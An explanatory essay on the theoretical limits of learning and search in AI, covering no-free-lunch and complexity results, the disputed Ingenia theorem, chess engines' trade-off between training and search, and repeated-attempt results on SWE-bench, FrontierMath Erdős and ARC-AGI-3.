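Suppose past tasks and new ones come independently from the same source, q. Past data can then help with a new task only by revealing something about q, and there can't be more to reveal than the length of the shortest program that describes it, K(q). This gives a limit on what learning can achieve:

log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q).

If a 50-bit program describes the source, training can never make the search more than about 10¹⁵ times faster, no matter how much data there is. (One statement of the theorem has an equals sign here, but the proof supports only the upper limit.)

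The extreme case is Solomonoff's model of the world, in which simpler solutions are more likely. A short program describes that entire distribution, so there is almost nothing to learn from past samples, even though individual solutions can be complicated. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning to reason helps most when the source of the data is complex. This seems to contradict the usual view in machine learning that simplicity makes learning easier, but that view concerns accuracy on new data, while theirs concerns the time saved in a search that would succeed anyway. The limit on the time saved is high, since a source that took 1,000 bits to describe would allow a speed-up of up to 10³⁰¹ times.

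Human writing seems to be far more complex than that. According to Hilberg's law, the information shared by two consecutive stretches of text, each n tokens long, keeps growing in proportion to n^β. Measurements on large collections of text put β at about 0.8. Achille and Soatto extend the law to stretches of different lengths and assume that it also holds for chains of thought. For a solution T tokens long and n tokens of training data, where n is much larger than T, they get

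log(speed-up) = T^β − β·T/n^(1−β),

leaving out a constant. The first term is the most that training can achieve, and it is larger for longer solutions. The second shrinks as the data grows. With β at 0.8, ten times as much training data as the solution contains gives about half of the maximum, while reaching 95 per cent takes about a million times as much.

To show how such a law could arise, they describe an artificial world with an endless list of fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly and most hardly ever. However much someone has read, there are always more facts to learn that will come up again. A solver could benefit in the same way from an endless supply of useful theorems or routines. Soatto, however, describes most tasks as combinations of an "ultimately finite" collection of methods. If a finite program also described how tasks combine the methods, the benefit of learning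 would eventually level off. Measurements of Hilberg's law can't show whether it does, because they cover only a finite amount of text.

### With unlimited computing there is no need to learn

The same theory implies that a solver with enough time does not need to learn. Suppose an untrained solver needs 2⁶⁰ steps for a task. With a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps, it must learn at least 20 bits of relevant information. With 2⁵⁰ steps it must learn at least 10, and with 2⁶⁰ it needs none, because exhaustive search will find the answer in time. If training rewards only correct answers and does not limit or penalize computing time, the solver can get a perfect score without learning anything about the task.

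Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime. They expect a growing model to learn more at first, because it has more room to store what it learns. Once it can solve every task within its budget, a larger budget reduces how much it needs to know. They warn that rising benchmark scores could therefore hide a loss of insight, and they recommend measuring success per unit of computing. They also suggest subtracting a time penalty from the reward during training, which some developers already do to save money.

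The theorem doesn't show that AI models become less insightful as they grow larger, which is Soatto's stronger warning. It shows that a model with a large enough budget could do without learning, but not that training would produce such a model, and the curve of rising and falling insight is an illustration, not a measurement. The budget needed for hard problems is also enormous, about 4 × 10¹⁶ years per task in the 100-bit example. Soatto accepts that no single model size marks the boundary, because the value of time varies so much, from milliseconds in automated trading to centuries in science.

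### When the verifier gives only a score

Many tasks have no clear point of success. However good a delivery route is, a shorter one may exist, so a solver has to decide when to stop looking. Achille and Soatto treat this as a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which someone pays to open each closed box and may keep only the best prize found.

Weitzman's rule gives each box a threshold, the value of the best prize so far at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the cost. Suppose a box costs 1 to open and contains either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. If the best prize so far is worth z, the expected improvement is (10 − z)/2, which equals the cost when z is 8, so the box's threshold is 8. The best strategy is to open boxes in order of threshold, highest first, and to stop once the best prize is worth at least as much as every remaining threshold.

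For a language model, each box is another stretch of reasoning, and some boxes can be opened only after others. Weitzman's guarantee requires that the solver know the odds in advance and that opening one box reveal nothing about the others. Neither condition usually holds for a chain of thought, so the model has to learn to forecast how much another thousand tokens would improve its answer. The verifier can't help with this forecast because it scores only answers the model has already found.

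## Do impossibility theorems rule out an efficient general solver?

Levin's universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any specialized algorithm, but the constant is too large for the method to be useful. The theorems that seem to rule out a much better general solver each cover either an average over all possible problems or the hardest instances of a very broad family. Some are about search in general, some are about tasks that any general solver would face, such as planning, and one from 2024 is about machines that learn to behave like people. Showing that the problems people care about are among the hard ones takes a further argument, which is usually missing.

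### Averaged over all functions, every search method ties

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It concerns a solver that searches a finite set for a good point and can learn about the points only by probing them one at a time. It shows that all methods that never probe the same point twice do equally well when averaged over every possible function from points to values.

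An example with three points, a, b and c, shows why. If the value at each point is yes or no, there are eight possible functions. Method 1 probes a, then b, then c. Method 2 probes b first, then a if the value at b is yes or c if it is no, and then the remaining point.

| Values at a, b, c | Answers method 1 sees, in order | Answers method 2 sees, in order |
|---|---|---|
| N N N | N N N | N N N |
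| N N Y | N N Y | N Y N |
| N Y N | N Y N | Y N N |
| N Y Y | N Y Y | Y N Y |
| Y N N | Y N N | N N Y |
| Y N Y | Y N Y | N Y Y |
| Y Y N | Y Y N | Y Y N |
| Y Y Y | Y Y Y | Y Y Y |

Both methods produce the same eight sequences of answers, though for different functions. Any score that depends only on the answers therefore has the same average for both. For example, each method finds its first yes on the first probe for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one.

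A cleverer method doesn't change this. Anyone who knows the method and the sequence of answers can work out which answer belongs to which point. Different functions therefore always give different sequences, so the eight functions produce all eight possible sequences. The same counting works for any number of points and values. It also means that earlier answers don't help predict later ones. After a yes at a and at b, two functions remain, one with a yes at c and one with a no.

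The tie depends on counting all eight functions equally. Suppose a, b and c are increasing temperatures and the function records whether a metal melts at each one. A metal that melts at one temperature also melts at any higher one, so only NNN, NNY, NYY and YYY are possible. A method that starts with the hottest temperature finds a yes on its first probe whenever there is one, while method 1 needs two probes on average in those cases.

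Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, if every function in a set counts equally, all methods tie if and only if rearranging a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. The melting functions fail this test, because NNY is in the set and NYN isn't. To pass, a set must contain, for each number of yeses, either all the functions with that number or none of them, so only 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets pass. With more points, the proportion quickly becomes negligible.

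### What short descriptions add

A defender of the theorem could answer that a general solver doesn't know in advance which structure its problems will have. One reply is to assume only that the problems have short descriptions, or low Kolmogorov complexity. Listing the values of a yes-or-no function on 1,000 points takes 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one function in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short. Almost all the functions that Wolpert and Macready average over are therefore as patternless as a list of coin tosses.

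Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argued in 2013 that a preference for short descriptions would help a learner in every structured domain, without domain-specific knowledge. The gain is smaller for search, because a function can be simple but hard to search. A program that checks a 40-bit password is only a little longer than the password, yet guessing the password takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2014 that weighting functions by their description length makes some search methods better than others, but functions like the password check limit the advantage.

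The theorem also assumes that the solver can only probe. A solver that could read the password program might find the password written in it. SAT solvers read the clauses of a formula, and the quick method for nim uses the rules of the game, so the theorem doesn't apply to either.

### Planning

Other arguments start from a task that a general solver would have to perform, such as planning. In the standard formal version of planning, a situation is a list of facts, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

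The difficulty arises partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, suppose an agent has to turn on a row of lights that all start off. It may switch on a light only if every light to its right is on, and doing so switches all of those off. With three lights, the only possible sequence is 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, which is counting in binary. Forty lights take about 1.1 × 10¹² actions.

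Bylander's result covers arbitrary collections of actions, including ones designed to imitate a computer. Planning is much easier with many real collections. For example, a robot that has to rearrange stacks of blocks can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, moving each block at most twice. If it moves only the blocks that are out of place or above one that is out of place, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a robot rarely needs the shortest one.

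### Decisions with hidden information

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied agents whose actions have uncertain results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent knows the probabilities and always sees its current state, a program can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the number of states. If the agent has only partial information about its state, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for a limited number of steps.

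The best action may now depend on everything the agent has seen. With two possible clues per step, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis constructed hard instances in which the agent doesn't know which clause of a logical formula its choices have to satisfy.

They also showed that even with unlimited computing beforehand, the agent most likely couldn't act optimally using polynomial memory and polynomial time per decision. So no amount of advance training would probably be enough to make a general solver optimal on every problem of this kind within those limits.

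Planning is even harder when there is no limit on the number of steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can then always tell whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Allowing approximate answers doesn't help.

The proof relies on distant rewards counting as much as immediate ones. Suppose instead that rewards count for 10 per cent less with each step and none exceeds 1. All the rewards after the first 100 steps are then worth at most 0.00027 in total, so an agent that ignores them loses almost nothing. The agent still has to solve the finite problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

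### Probabilistic inference

A general solver would also have to reason from uncertain evidence. It could do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probabilities of each uncertain quantity in terms of the quantities that directly influence it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard.

In the party example from the discussion of SAT solvers, suppose each of the seven guests tosses a coin to decide whether to come. Of the 128 possible guest lists, 15 obey all six rules, so the rules hold with probability 15/128. For any set of rules, this probability is above zero exactly when a valid guest list exists, so a program that calculated it would also solve SAT.

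Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard too. A program that always outputs 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee a smaller error for every network and every piece of evidence.

To see why, suppose n guests each toss a coin to decide whether to attend, and an alarm sounds if the resulting guest list satisfies all the rules. If it doesn't, the alarm still sounds by accident with probability 2^(−2n). When no valid guest list exists, the probability that the rules hold given that the alarm has sounded is zero. When at least one exists, the coin tosses produce a valid list with probability at least 2^(−n), which is much higher than the probability of a false alarm. The probability that the rules hold given the alarm is then at least 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), or 0.992 for seven guests. Even a crude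 estimate of this probability would therefore reveal whether a valid list exists.

This works only if the accident is extremely unlikely. Dagum and Luby proved in 1997 that a randomised program can quickly approximate the answer in any network without probabilities close to zero, provided the number of observations is fixed.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory is of no practical use for understanding the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. The post is right about generality, but Dagum and Luby's theorem covers approximate answers, and randomness wouldn't remove the difficulty unless it also made NP-complete problems easy. Given these results, any solver will fail or take too long on some instances. People do too, so the results don't rule out a solver as general as a person.

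### The claim that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-level cognition is intractable, and that nobody will therefore build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by machine learning in the foreseeable future.

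In their argument, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She has error-free, unbiased samples of what people do in various situations, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with a behaviour b. The samples come from a distribution 𝒟.

Ingenia also has a limit K on the length of her program. With probability at least δ(n), she has to find a program A within that limit such that

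Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose 4 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, and ε(n) is 1/n². For situations of 1,000 bits, Ingenia's program then has to be human-like only 4.0001 per cent of the time. The requirement is deliberately very low, so that a proof of hardness would also apply to any more ambitious goal.

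The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each sample consists of an n-bit question and a one-bit answer, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits answers every question correctly.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

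The task is to decide which case holds. The extra term in the second case is tiny (2⁻¹⁰⁰ if n is 10,000 and γ is one half), so the two cases are almost as far apart as they can be. Even so, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
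2. Run the learning method on samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
3. Repeat this a polynomial number of times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of the learning method finds one that beats chance with probability at least δ(n). Since δ(n) shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ, a large enough polynomial number of runs will almost certainly include a success. In the chance case, no program beats chance, so every run fails. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two cases in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Like his result, this conclusion depends on the unproved belief that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised solution.

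Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations, and that it seems human-like only because people haven't tested it hard enough. They extend the argument to individual abilities such as language and reasoning. In their view, engineers couldn't build a mind out of parts either, because a fast way to make and combine the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

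### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap between the proof and the claim. The distribution 𝒟 initially describes human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method has to work on whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. That distribution need not have anything to do with people, as long as a program can sample from it quickly. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which Guerzhoy points out researchers have broadly known since the 1980s. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published his objection in 2026.

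He illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of test images. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although a neural network did it well in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

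The mistake is like calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. If every clause of the formula has only two conditions, a program can solve it in polynomial time. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of the game, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success, and they concluded that the real task must be at least as hard. But they also made her task harder by requiring one method to work on every distribution, so that conclusion doesn't follow.

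The proof also depends on the limit on program length. In the chance case, no program of at most k bits beats guessing, but a longer one might. If the learning method could return longer programs, we could no longer tell from a good result which case was true, and the reduction would fail. The proof therefore applies to learners that have to find a program within a tight length limit. AI developers mostly don't face such a limit, since they can usually add parameters.

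Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. The first needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. The second is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes unlearnable functions such as the scrambling used in cryptography. But people usually need pen and paper for that, and a learner that could see the written steps would have an easier task. For a learner that couldn't see them, the task might be impossible, but only in the uninteresting sense that nobody, however intelligent, can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key.

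A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Another bias might suit human behaviour, even if a search without any bias would be hopeless. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will find such a bias, or that AGI is possible.

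Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest have since repeated the original claim, writing in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The paper's main text doesn't discuss the objection. Van Rooij told Radboud University, in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close". A hardness theorem of this kind can't support such a forecast even if its assumptions hold, because it gives no running time for any particular problem size. For the same reason, the theorem on n × n chess doesn't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

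Their advice to psychologists is better supported and doesn't depend on the theorem. They warn against using AI systems in place of human participants and against treating a good prediction as an explanation. People could predict the tides from tables long before they understood what caused them.

### The argument from evolved minds

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses the existence of human minds to argue against claims that producing human-level language is intractable. If a physical process on Earth produced organisms that can speak, and if producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds P = NP easier to believe, since a minority of experts already take it seriously.

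Guerzhoy's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that no feasible physical process could produce a mind. But a third possibility is more plausible than either of his, which is that evolution may have faced an instance of the problem that was easy enough. Intractability concerns whole families of problems and their hardest instances, while evolution produced one kind of mind on one planet. Guerzhoy makes the same distinction against van Rooij when he separates human behaviour from arbitrary distributions, and here it counts against his own dilemma.

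*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. This is further evidence that useful problems can be easy even if the hardest ones aren't.

Evolution also searched on an enormous scale. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 10³⁰ new bacteria and similar cells form every year. At that rate, about 4 × 10³⁹ would form in four billion years. A search that large could succeed on Earth and still be far beyond any laboratory. Nobody knows how much of it was necessary, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and engineers don't have to copy its method.

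Guerzhoy himself raises the possibility of a selection effect. Even if minds evolved on only one planet in 10²⁰, everyone who asked how likely minds are to evolve would live on such a planet, so we can infer little about the odds from our own existence.

Finally, evolution had no recordings of human behaviour to learn from. Its success shows that some physical process can produce a mind, but not that training on text can.

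### How much can a language model compute per token?

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models amount to claims about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data. Others concern what it could compute even after perfect training. For example, an n-gram model, which picks each word from only a fixed number of previous words, can't add two arbitrarily long numbers no matter how much text it has seen.

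Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka make an argument of this kind about current language models in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). For a prompt of N tokens, a model that represents each token with d numbers does roughly N²·d operations before it produces the next token. With 1,000 tokens and d = 4,000, that is about 4 × 10⁹ operations, whatever the prompt asks for. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some tasks need more. The Sikkas conclude that a model can't reliably carry out such tasks, or check another system's work when the check itself needs more operations than the model does.

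This is correct for a single token. A one-line prompt can ask for the result of applying a scrambling function 10¹⁵ times in a row. The model can't produce that result immediately unless the function has a shortcut or the model has memorised the answer.

But a model can write intermediate steps and read them back. Suppose a model is given a list of swaps of five cups and asked where each cup ended up. If it has a fixed number of layers, it probably can't answer immediately for arbitrarily long lists, but each step is easy if it writes down the order of the cups after every swap. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that an idealised model of this type can solve exactly the problems in P if it can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. Their theorem shows that suitable settings for the model exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

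The Sikkas anticipate this reply and answer that each reasoning step has the same limit as before, and that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. The limit on each step isn't a serious obstacle, because a computer's processor also does only a little work at a time. The limit on tokens matters more. A model that does 4 × 10⁹ operations per token and writes 100,000 tokens does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so it can't complete a calculation that needs 10²⁰ operations.

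Researchers at Apple tested models' long reasoning in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed at around ten discs, which take 1,023 moves. Alex Lawsen replied that the largest versions required more output than the models could write, and that models did well on 15 discs when asked for a program that prints the moves. But the full list of moves for ten discs would have fitted within the output limit, so the failures there suggest that the models made mistakes in long sequences of simple steps.

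A program avoids such mistakes and isn't bound by the language model's limit on computation per token. The model needs only a few hundred tokens to write a program that runs for 10¹⁵ steps, or to pass a list of cities to a travelling salesman program. The combined system is then limited by the computer that runs the program and by the model's choice of program.

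## How much search does learning save?

Learning can replace a large amount of search. One chess program from 2024 plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead. But the saving comes from computation done during training. On the hardest problems, language models still use most of their computation on attempts that fail.

### Shannon's practical program

Shannon knew that perfect chess was impractical to compute, so most of his 1950 paper is about a program that would play well. The program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, using an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a score. His example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total. If White is a rook ahead but has one more weak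 pawn than Black and 10 more legal moves, the score is 5 − 0.5 + 1 = 5.5.

Shannon described two ways to use such a function. A type A program follows every line of play to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ positions, so a machine that evaluates one per microsecond needs more than 16 minutes for each move. It also plays badly because it may stop searching in the middle of an exchange. If a line ends with White capturing a queen, the program scores White as a queen ahead even when Black is about to recapture.

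A type B program considers only promising moves, such as checks, captures and threats, and follows each line until the position is quiet. Shannon took this idea from human players. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one of his experiments a master looked at 44 positions before choosing a move. The type A program would examine about 20 million times as many.

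A type B program may skip the move that matters, such as a sacrifice that looks like a blunder. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, programmers preferred type B until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

### Fewer positions, more work on each

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second. People designed the function it used to evaluate them. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn how to evaluate positions and guess which moves were worth considering. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

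Counting positions exaggerates the saving, because AlphaZero evaluated far fewer positions than Stockfish but did much more computation on each. It ran its neural network on four specialised chips, each capable of 92 trillion simple operations per second, so it could use up to 6 billion operations per position. Stockfish used about 1,600 clock cycles per position.

AlphaZero also needed computation for training. It learned from games that 5,000 chips generated over nine hours, a total of 45,000 chip-hours. A match game used about 12 chip-hours, so training took the same number of chip-hours as about 3,750 match games. DeepMind had to do this training only once, and every later game benefited from it.

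These results are now out of date. Since 2020, Stockfish has used its own small neural network, which is fast enough to run while the program searches many millions of positions per second. The Chessprogramming wiki describes most current programs as closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity. The best programs have ratings of around 3,600, based on games against other programs. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but no human player can compete with these programs.

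### Chess without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program can play chess by learning alone, without search. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave them 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the scores. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

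Its rating in fast games against people on the website Lichess was 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Its rating was only about 2,300 against other programs, perhaps because they punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

The program's only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to recur and may let a won game end in a draw. It can also fail to make progress when it rates several moves as certain to win, like the player in Fraenkel's example who moves a queen around for ever without giving checkmate. The researchers used Stockfish to finish such games. Even their largest networks did not match Stockfish's evaluations perfectly.

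Stockfish had already done the search when it produced the training data. It searched for about a twentieth of a second on each of the 15 billion examples, which took some 24 years of processor time in total.

A network can also learn to recognise things that are difficult to detect by search. In a chess fortress, one side has fewer pieces but an unbreakable defence. A program that looks ahead may wrongly rate the position as a win for the stronger side, because that side keeps its advantage in every line. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises one such position as a draw and finds the only move that preserves the draw.

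### The exchange rate between training and playing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search could be replaced by training. He trained small versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until it no longer looked ahead at all.

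Suppose training costs $1,000 and each game costs $1. Ten times as much training costs an extra $9,000 and saves about 93 cents per game, so it pays for itself after roughly 9,600 games. For only a few games, doing more search is much cheaper.

Jones had thought of computing during play as much less demanding than computing during training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position that might arise.

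He also found that a program with twice as much computing as its opponent wins about two games in three. The same would happen if each program drew a number of random strategies proportional to its computing, and the one with the best strategy won. If one program draws 200 strategies and the other draws 100, the first has a 2/3 chance of drawing the best of the 300. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), by Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros, reports a similar relationship in Connect Four and Pentago.

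Learning didn't remove the exponential growth. Adding one row and one column to a Hex board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones only tested boards up to 9 × 9, so we can't tell from his results whether that rate continues on larger boards.

### Asking a language model many times

A user can search with a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking each answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

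1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, and 500 have a 99 per cent chance.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system that made only one attempt fixed 43 per cent.

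If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. Even a fault with a 1 per cent chance of being fixed per attempt would remain after 250 attempts only 8 per cent of the time. Most of the 44 per cent that remained must therefore have been much harder than that.

This variety makes progress slow. Brown and colleagues found that the fraction c of problems solved at least once in k attempts often fits the formula ln c = −a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants. Such a curve through their two SWE-bench results would reach about 70 per cent at 2,500 attempts and 80 per cent at 25,000. The second step adds ten times as many attempts as the first but solves fewer additional problems.

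In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt was right, so the user needs a way to recognise the right one. If the verifier makes mistakes, the method can fail. Suppose one answer in 100 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. On a harder problem, where one answer in 10,000 is right, it accepts one right answer and about 100 wrong ones out of the same number of attempts.

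More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in 2024 that a weak model with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers may therefore never match a stronger model's single attempt, however often it tries. A verifier can also reject correct answers, and if it always does so for some problem, the search never ends.

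### Sixty-eight open problems with a reliable verifier

Formal proofs largely avoid this difficulty. In the programming language Lean, a small program can check every step of a proof, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each system had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

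*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across these attempts and the original run, Astra solved five problems at least once.

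| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts cost little more than $5,000. The rest of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved. As with the software faults, repeated attempts mostly showed which problems Astra could solve fairly reliably and which it couldn't solve at all.

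Readers can therefore learn little about the cost of a search from a list of its successes. OpenAI had earlier announced that an internal version of Astra had obtained results on ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, close to the cost of Epoch's successful attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the cost of the whole search without knowing how many other problems it tried.

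The $300 limit also has to cover the translation into Lean, which can be far harder than the argument itself. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a result that the 18 pages could cite. Astra may therefore have found ideas that it couldn't formalise within the limit.

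Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, compared with the earlier score of two. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Astra's result at $300 per problem still stands, but a larger search with a newer model clearly solved more of the problems.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

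ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of efficiency. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, describe the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If a system finishes a level in a actions, and a typical successful person took h on a first try, its score for the level is

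S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. Unfinished levels score nothing. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first three of five levels scores at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

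These rules make blind trial and error almost worthless. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, and they stop a system after it takes five times as many actions as a person typically needs. But only actions in the game count, so a system that has worked out the rules can examine thousands of possible moves internally without losing points. The score measures how much experience a system needs, which may be small even when the system does an enormous amount of computing.

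In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

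| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,100 | 98.6%, about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, about $40,700 | 99.9%, about $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5%, about $38,200 | 98.0%, about $21,300 |
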